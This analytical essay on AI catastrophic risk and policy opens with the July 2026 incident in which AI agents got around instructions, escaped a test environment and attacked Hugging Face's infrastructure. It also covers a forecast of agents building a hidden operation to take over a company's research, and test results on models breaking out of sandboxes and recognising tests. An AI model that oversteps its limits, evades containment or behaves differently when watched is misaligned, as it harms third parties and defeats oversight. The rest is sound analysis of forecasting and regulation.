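Soon after the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compares the attack with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She feels the attack is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She thinks another increase of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and gradually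 take control of the company's research. She expects agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, and she is not sure there will be another warning as clear.

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal interprets the same events as a containment failure. Its two writers have spent their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about technology and the environment, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They argue that OpenAI trained its models in a way that rewarded undetected cheating, then gave them impossible problems and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The essay compares such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous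 misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and they worry more about what governments and criminals will deliberately do with AI.

OpenAI's account supports both interpretations. The company calls the incident a "warning shot". It also found, in a test it built afterwards, that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access and use of a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in July did not understand what those findings meant. This is a familiar kind of organisational failure, and better procedures would help.

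But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried. They had clear instructions to use only one specified method, but they looked for ways around that limit. The essay's claim that every prominent incident took place in a setting designed to test the models' limits also fits badly with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents first used an unauthorised message board in May, during training. A test flight of a prototype aircraft should not damage other people's property, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in this test.

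Cotra's estimate of "more than half of the way" is an impression, because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. The remaining distance may include the hardest parts, such as staying hidden from people who are actively looking. These agents caused an outage, left tens of thousands of messages behind and got in one another's way. Cotra replies that they were trying to deceive a scorer, and could have been much stealthier if they had been trying to deceive people. That is plausible, but the incident did not test how well they could hide from people.

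The two explanations are compatible as accounts of July 2026. Their disagreement is about whether ordinary security will keep working as models improve.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Several kinds of evidence would help, and researchers could collect most of them without waiting for another breach:

| What to observe | If ordinary security is enough | If the breach was an early sign of worse |
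|---|---|---|
| Everyday use with safeguards on | Serious incidents stay confined to training and tests | Agents attack outside systems during normal work |
| Models that do not suspect a test | They behave as well as in tests | The old behaviour returns |
| Retraining without the faulty tasks | The behaviour disappears | It persists or takes a new form |
| Networks with active defenders | Defenders detect and remove the agents | Agents get in and stay hidden |

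The best result so far for ordinary security comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 it tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5, from June, used passwords or files outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The models became more capable over those months, so the results count against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with capability.

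However, Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test. A low average may also give less protection than it seems to, since a single agent started the main message board in July and hundreds of others joined once it existed. Researchers would need to test large groups of agents as well as individual ones.

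Finding the root cause requires more access than outsiders had in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also like them to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour came from a few badly designed tasks, developers could fix those tasks, but if it persisted without them, it would be much harder to treat the breach as a single company's mistake.

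AISI plans to add active defenders to its cyber ranges, which would show whether agents can avoid detection when somebody is looking for them. Cotra's forecast can also be partly checked. Her six months end in February 2027, and by then developers could test in a controlled setting whether their agents can set up a hidden operation and keep it running. Waiting to see whether one turns up would be a poor test, because a successful one would stay hidden.

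## Whether disputed probabilities of catastrophe can guide policy

Until researchers have run such tests, anyone who wants to weigh an AI catastrophe against other dangers has to guess how likely it is. Many people state their guess as a number, known as their "p(doom)". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% and described her view as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), would call a view techno-optimistic only if the number were about a thousand times lower. Their paper sets out the main case against using these numbers in government.

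### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments justify limits on people's freedom. By that standard, a probability of catastrophe cannot justify a restriction unless someone can explain how they arrived at it. Their essay covers three ways to do that.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers, known as a reference class, have had accidents in the past. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations. For human extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as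 reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen, because they have a theory of the process. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

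People might still trust a forecaster who relies on judgement and cannot explain a number, if that forecaster has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to an event so unlike any that people have forecast before. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction either. They add that scoring hardly penalises forecasters who exaggerate the probability of very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

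That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. A simpler test would detect a large exaggeration. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the 1% is accurate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them happens. If none does, the forecaster is probably exaggerating. But this test needs hundreds of comparable rare events, and human extinction by AI is a single event, so the objection still holds for it.

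Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That rule is defensible in an argument about restrictions, but it does not show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

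In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase existential risk, and they prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### The case for stating a number

A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Both points are fair. Discrediting the estimates removes one argument for restricting AI without supplying an argument for leaving it unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to rely on their argument about legitimacy.

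Molly Hickman, who has worked for two forecasting organisations, replied that anyone who recommends a policy is already relying on some estimate. Readers interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, so such words hide the estimate, whereas a number shows how far apart two people are. Numbers can also show what would change their minds. In an example adapted from hers, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts them at 10% and 80%.

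If the attack happens, the first person can consistently raise their estimate of catastrophe as much as a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, and the second can raise theirs to at most 12.5%. These limits hold because the chance of catastrophe after the attack, multiplied by the chance of the attack, cannot exceed the original chance of catastrophe. Seeing whether the attack happens will resolve their disagreement about cyberattacks, but it won't bring them close to agreement about catastrophe. Even if both raise their estimates as far as they can, the estimates will be more than a thousandfold apart.

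Hickman's best evidence that forecasts of unusual events can be useful comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still telling readers it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters were reacting to visible troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether they were right.

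She also values numbers because they make people accountable. She suggests that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI's dangers. A large forecasting tournament has since tested whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Since nobody could yet check a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts accurately.

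The institute published the results in July 2023 and summarised them in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more.

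Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them in their lifetimes. People who were very worried about AI gave unusually high forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

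Both medians may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also received a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them 5%, which may have pulled their answers towards that figure. Wording can greatly change the answers of people who have not thought about the subject. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An institute employee, replying to readers of the announcement, thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

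The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was low partly because they doubted AI progress. When asked to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled the estimate, to 1%. Part of the gap between the groups was therefore a disagreement about AI capabilities, which the superforecasters have so far predicted less accurately than the other group.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's check, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast.

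The check found no significant relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens Hickman's hope that a track record will show whom to believe, and the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if anyone does. But 38 questions answered within three years are a small test, and many concerned rare events or slow changes. More answers are due in 2030, including whether AGI exists by then in Nick Bostrom's opinion. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

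The tournament's forecasts, including those reported in the 2025 article, all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Later numbers are harder to compare. In September 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going really badly with AI, but this is one person's opinion about a looser outcome than extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he found it awkward to be so far from both groups.

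When the institute asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The eightfold difference between their probability estimates did not matter for that decision, though it could matter for others.

### Which decisions depend on the number

If nothing else is at stake, a policy is worth adopting when

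probability of the catastrophe × fraction of the risk the policy removes × loss > cost of the policy.

The lowest probability of catastrophe at which a policy pays is its cost divided by the product of the loss and the fraction of the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by 1% pays if the probability is above $1 billion ÷ (0.01 × $100 trillion), or 0.1%. A licensing scheme that costs $50 billion and cuts the risk by 5% pays above 1%. A pause in frontier development that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 10% pays above 10%.

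The table shows the expected benefit of each policy at four probabilities. Three come from the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI, and the lowest is an estimate that someone much more sceptical might give.

| Probability of catastrophe | Reporting rule (cost $1 billion) | Licensing (cost $50 billion) | Pause (cost $1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (a sceptic) | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
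| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $3.8 billion | $19 billion | $38 billion |
| 3% (median AI expert) | $30 billion | $150 billion | $300 billion |
| 12% (a quarter of AI experts gave this or more) | $120 billion | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The median superforecaster and the median expert would both adopt the reporting rule and reject the pause, so the government needs to decide which of them is right only for licensing. The pause depends on whether the median expert or the most worried quarter of experts is right. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject all three policies.

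The other inputs are also guesses. If the reporting rule cut the risk by only 0.1%, its threshold would rise to 1%, and the median superforecaster's estimate would no longer justify it. That could easily happen, since reports reduce the risk only if officials act on them in time. If the pause cut the risk by half, its threshold would fall to 2%, and the median expert's estimate would justify it. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even a pause that removed the whole risk would save an expected $380 billion, less than its $1 trillion cost.

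A pause could also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead. In that case, no probability of catastrophe would justify a pause, and a higher probability would make it more harmful. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore want opposite policies. The tournament's headline numbers do not help resolve this disagreement, because they estimate how likely a catastrophe is and not how much any policy would change that likelihood.

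Another reader of the essay pointed out that it is unclear what a p(doom) assumes about prevention. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it. But AI developers work on controlling their systems anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so a forecast "without safety measures" describes a world that will not exist. Policymakers would learn more from pairs of forecasts, one with a particular law and one without it. These would still be judgements, but comparing them would give an estimate of the law's effect on the risk, which is what the decision depends on.

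### Small probabilities of enormous losses

A loss of $100 trillion is far too low for extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, not counting anyone not yet born. This makes the loss 800 times as large and lowers every threshold by the same factor. The pause's expected benefit would exceed its cost at any probability above about 1 in 8,000, so even the median superforecaster would support it.

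That conclusion should not carry much weight, because the agencies' figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Nobody could spend $80,000 trillion, which is more than 700 years of world output. Still, the choice of a value for the loss can matter more than the whole dispute between superforecasters and experts, so a government that publishes only its probability leaves out an assumption that may have determined its decision.

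The longtermist calculation, which counts future generations, can justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. The usual problem with the wager is that the same reasoning supports too many actions, including opposite ones. If a one-in-a-billion chance that a pause would save humanity justifies pausing AI development, then a one-in-a-billion chance that faster development would save humanity from a pandemic justifies speeding it up. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to say which is larger.

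One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, although any cut-off is arbitrary. Another is to limit how much any single loss can count. But neither would justify dismissing the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38%, which are not tiny. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1%, and governments regulate cars heavily. The better objection is that the 3% has no sound basis, unlike the figure for car accidents.

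Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem either, because one alarming estimate can decide the policy even if the government gives it only modest credence. If a government thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate. Using the average is still correct for someone who maximises expected value.

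### Looking for policies that survive many futures

Robust decision making tries to avoid settling on a probability at all. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and water planners on the Colorado River have since used it. It has four main steps:

1. List the policies under consideration and the assumptions people dispute.
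2. Calculate how each policy performs under many combinations of those assumptions, often thousands.
3. Find the conditions in which a promising policy does badly.
4. Change the policy to deal with that weakness, and test it again.

The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best policy in few of them. A common measure is regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available in the same future. The table applies this measure to the earlier example. A pause cuts the risk by 10% in three of the futures and raises it by 10% in the last one.

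| Future | Regret with no new rule | Regret with the reporting rule | Regret with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.01%, pause works | 0 | $0.9 billion | $999 billion |
| Risk of 3%, pause works | $29 billion | 0 | $729 billion |
| Risk of 20%, pause works | $1,000 billion | $801 billion | 0 |
| Risk of 20%, pause backfires | $199 billion | 0 | $3,199 billion |

The reporting rule has the smallest worst-case regret and is close to the best choice in three of the four futures. It does too little in the third row, where the risk is high and a pause would work. An analyst would then look for something to add, such as a standby power to order a pause. The addition would help only if officials could tell which of the futures in the third and fourth rows they faced, and for that they would have to find out whether rivals would also stop, as well as how dangerous the models were.

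The method suits cases where people agree on how a policy works but disagree about the conditions it will meet. Water planners have tested models of rivers and reservoirs, so they can calculate what happens to a city's supply if rainfall falls by a tenth. Nobody has a comparable model of how licensing affects the chance of losing control of AI. The 10% effects in the example are assumptions, and running them in ten thousand combinations would not make them more reliable.

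Choosing which futures to include also requires a judgment about probability. Replacing the 20% in the third row with 50% raises the reporting rule's worst-case regret to $3,501 billion and makes the pause the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Nobody has assigned a probability to any row, but leaving out the 50% future treats it as too implausible to matter. People who disagree about the risk will disagree about which rows belong in the table. With this method, they can at least see which row changes the answer, and whether to include that row may be a narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity.

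### Scenarios and terrorism insurance

A table of possible futures can include only those that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A regulator assessing a new drug knows that it might damage the liver and what liver damage looks like, but needs to find out how often it happens. For frontier AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is about as bad as things can get.

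Carpenter and colleagues take part of their solution from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers receive the bomb's size, the wind speed and the contaminated area, and work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

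The proposal applies this to AI in repeated rounds. An agency writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often this would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes it and writes another scenario.

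In an invented example, a scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a loss of $500 billion adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst without the procedure had a 30% chance of thinking of the scenario, that analyst's total would on average be $350 million a year too low. *Dark Speculation* models the sum of such omissions over many scenarios. In its model, the procedure helps most in the early rounds if other analysts gradually get better at imagining catastrophes for themselves.

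Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters guards against exaggeration. The writers imagine something terrible, and the underwriters can then judge it very unlikely. A detailed story also shows where somebody could intervene. In the subway scenario, the AI company could detect the request, or the police could watch laboratories that stock the necessary materials. Such measures may be useful even if the probability estimate is worthless.

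The probabilities are the weakest part of the proposal. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate the size of their losses, which they can calculate from the contaminated area and their own policies. The exercise does not show that they can estimate how often terrorists will attack, let alone how often an AI system will escape control. Underwriters would be relying on judgement, since they would face the same lack of reference classes and theory that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Detailed scenarios may also mislead them, because psychologists have found that added detail often makes a story feel more believable even though it makes the story less probable.

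The model also depends on the underwriters' errors about losses cancelling out on average. If they consistently overestimate, each new scenario pushes the total further from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues examine that possibility separately and find that a false alarm is more likely in the early rounds, when one exaggerated scenario makes up a larger share of the total. They also acknowledge that scenario writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters, and that real catastrophes may trigger one another, although the basic model treats them as independent. Another limit they acknowledge is that publishing the scenarios could give ideas to criminals, or show a misaligned AI system which actions people are watching for, so some might have to stay secret.

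Enormous losses are a problem here too, because a single end-of-the-world scenario with a large enough loss attached would outweigh every other scenario in the total. Carpenter and colleagues warn against adopting the most restrictive policy just because an exercise has produced a horrifying result, and they want any worst-case scenario to include how people would probably respond. This is sensible, but officials must still decide how much weight to give one terrible scenario. They cannot settle that by adding up the losses, and the underwriters have no past cases to check the weight against.

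## Why governments underprepare for harms that have not happened

Governments could ignore even a perfect estimate of the risk from AI. They prepared badly for pandemics even though pandemics had happened before, scientists expected another, and economists had estimated what preparing would cost. This suggests that weak evidence is not the only obstacle to preparing for extrapolated AI risks.

### Good evidence and little action

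In 2018 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) convened the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of political leaders and health experts, to monitor how ready the world was for a health emergency. In September 2019 the board's first report, *A World at Risk*, warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The death estimate was based on what the 1918 influenza would do to a population four times larger that can travel anywhere within 36 hours. That December, hospitals in Wuhan admitted the first known COVID-19 patients.

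The Board put the cost of acceptable preparedness at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. This often-repeated range has a narrow basis. The Board cites a general World Bank web page and a World Bank paper, which estimated an average of $1.69 for low- and middle-income countries that had already costed their national plans. That average is weak evidence of the cost in rich countries. A year later the Board's figure was $5 per person, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020).

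The case for spending the money holds despite this uncertainty. At $5 for each of about 7.7 billion people, preparedness would cost roughly $39 billion a year. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response projected in *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the WHO's member states, that the pandemic would cost $22 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. If a pandemic that expensive comes once a century, the average loss is $220 billion a year. The spending would then pay for itself by preventing about 18% of that loss. At $2 per person, it would have to prevent only 7%.

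No government could have done much in the three months after the 2019 warning, but similar advice had been available for years. The Independent Panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had produced 16 reports since the 2009 influenza pandemic. It found that governments and international bodies never implemented most of the recommendations. Governments may have been right to ignore some of the advice, but the main messages hardly changed from one report to the next.

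The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board is weaker than the body first proposed. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a United Nations panel proposed that the General Assembly create a high-level council on health crises. A task force set up to follow up on the proposal instead recommended a temporary body to report on preparedness. This led to the Board, which could publish warnings but had no power to make anyone act on them.

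Governments have prepared more after a scare. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led them to quickly finish negotiating international health rules, after a decade of slow talks. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea and cost the country $2.6 billion in tourism alone. South Korea contained a second potential outbreak in 2018. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board calls this pattern a "cycle of panic and neglect". There are exceptions. Nigeria, for example, had built a system for handling epidemics before Ebola arrived in 2014, and it quickly brought its cases under control.

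The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response blames politics for the failure to prepare, saying that nobody ever assembled a coalition powerful enough to push through the main reforms. According to *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response*, heads of government constantly monitored war, terrorism and economic instability but left pandemics largely to the health sector. A health minister can write a plan but cannot usually order the treasury to pay for it or the transport ministry to rehearse it. By 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies, but none was fully funded.

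However, the evidence about the threat of a pandemic was better than the evidence about how to prepare for one. Several systems scored countries on their readiness, but none of the rankings predicted how well countries would cope with COVID-19. The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, one of these systems. The scores gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly. A government that had spent money on raising its score might therefore have been less ready than it believed.

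The threat from AI and its possible remedies are less well understood than those for pandemics, and governments' record on pandemics gives little reason to expect that better evidence alone would make them act.

### What voters reward

Elections may be part of the reason governments underprepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared natural disasters, federal spending and votes in US counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief. It gained none for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of such spending prevents about $15 of future damage.

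Suppose a president has $100 million to spend. At the average rate in the study, spending it on preparedness would prevent $1.5 billion of damage. But people whose homes stay dry may never learn that a flood defence protected them, and the next big flood may come under a different president. Waiting and spending the money on relief would prevent no damage, but it would win more votes because the money would go to people who have just lost their homes and know who is helping them.

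*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) shows that sensible voters could also respond to disasters, because a disaster reveals something about how well their leaders perform. Voters can judge a relief effort within weeks, but they may have no way to tell a good preparedness programme from a wasteful one. Politicians face the same incentive whether voters are short-sighted or lack information.

Healy and Malhotra's results apply only loosely to AI. The $15 is an average for familiar disasters that happen often enough for economists to measure the damage, and nobody can calculate an equivalent for loss of control. Also, taxpayers fund flood defences, whereas developers would pay for most safeguards on frontier models, so a politician could support those safeguards without raising taxes. But developers know what a rule will cost them and can campaign against it, while the people it protects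 may never know they were in danger.

The electoral incentive to prepare is weakest for irreversible harms. After a flood, voters can punish a government that failed to prepare, and fear of this may persuade the next government to do better. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no later election in which voters could respond.

### Two legal standards for acting on a risk

A government agency that wants to act early may also have to satisfy a court. Two American cases from the 1970s and 1980s show how much the required evidence can vary.

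In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a manufacturer of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that reduced the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The company argued that this required proof of actual harm. Such proof was hard to find because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and no study could isolate the harm done by lead from cars.

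The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four. It held that a danger is a risk of harm, so the EPA did not have to wait for the harm to occur. When a law is precautionary and the science is uncertain, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, as long as it explained its reasoning and did not rely on guesswork. The court also held that a more severe harm can justify a rule at a lower probability.

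The Supreme Court was stricter in the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1 because it assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe. OSHA had not estimated how many deaths the lower limit would prevent.

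The Court struck the rule down, though no opinion had a majority. Four justices said in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". As a guide, they suggested that a one in a billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might consider one in a thousand significant. They did not require scientific certainty, and they let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. OSHA did the missing analysis and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

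Suppose an agency wanted to require developers to add safeguards against loss of control. Under the approach in *Ethyl*, it could cite laboratory experiments, the trend in time horizons and the attack on Hugging Face, and explain why together they indicate a danger. The severity of the outcome would strengthen the agency's case. Under the benzene standard, it would have to show that current practice more likely than not poses a significant risk. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would not be enough. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is above one in a thousand, but a court would probably want evidence about AI systems rather than a survey of opinions.

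The two decisions interpreted different laws, so Congress can largely choose which standard applies. After *Ethyl*, it rewrote parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The wording of an AI law would matter just as much. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A court could easily read "imminent" to require more than the *Ethyl* court did, and an agency would struggle to show that an extrapolated risk is imminent.

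Agencies would also find it hard to apply older laws to AI. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic importance, and in 2024 it ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. These limits don't apply to Congress, which can require testing or reporting without a finding of significant risk, so the law is a smaller obstacle than politics.

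### How governments agreed to protect the ozone layer

Governments sometimes do act together before the evidence is complete. In September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Chemists had described how CFCs could destroy ozone in 1974, but the size of the effect was uncertain. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 15% to less than 5%. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the negotiators did not base the treaty on the hole.

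The evidence was in some ways weaker than the evidence on pandemics, yet governments did much more. Several conditions helped, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply | A small number of companies train the leading models, though open-weight models follow within months |
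| A substitute | Companies expected to develop and sell replacements | Nobody has a model that is equally useful and known to be safe |
| A benefit from acting alone | The United States expected fewer skin cancers at home even if others did less | A country that stops alone is still exposed to its rivals' systems |
| Something to measure | Officials could count tonnes produced and traded | Officials can count computing power, but it is a poor guide to danger |

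American companies had another reason to accept a treaty. The EPA was already under legal pressure to regulate CFCs, and a domestic rule would have bound American producers but not their foreign competitors. AI developers could support a treaty for the same reason, but only if they face a credible threat of strict rules at home.

The treaty also made it easy to correct mistakes. It required a scientific review at least every four years and let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. It also gave poorer countries ten more years to comply and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1988 an international group of scientists concluded that CFCs were probably the main cause of the ozone hole, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. Governments began with a moderate commitment and strengthened it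 as the evidence improved, much as supporters of trigger rules recommend for AI.

The precedent is more encouraging for rules on testing and reporting than for a halt to frontier development, which would require countries to give up something they have no replacement for. One treaty's success also doesn't show how often governments can repeat it. They have found it much harder to agree to cut carbon dioxide, although the evidence on climate change is stronger than the evidence on ozone was in 1987.

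### Concern about AI and votes about data centres

Pressure from voters could make up for some of these weaknesses, but polls seem to give conflicting measures of its strength. When Gallup asked Americans in July 2026 to name the most important problem facing the country, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer it classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI (Gallup, 2026). Yet in an NBC News exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, conclude that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to deal with AI.

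Gallup's question measures salience, meaning how prominent an issue is compared with all the others. It offers no list, so people answer with whatever is already on their minds, and few name more than one or two problems. The exit poll named the issue and asked how much it had mattered, so a voter could call it a major factor and say the same about prices, healthcare and corruption. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that voters' top concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. It also breaks the 56% down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major".

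Some of the gap may reflect a real change, since Gallup's July poll came before an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about extinction, and before months of campaigning about data centres. But a late jump in the issue's importance to voters would be surprising. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities just before the election. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a poll of Wisconsin voters in which data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

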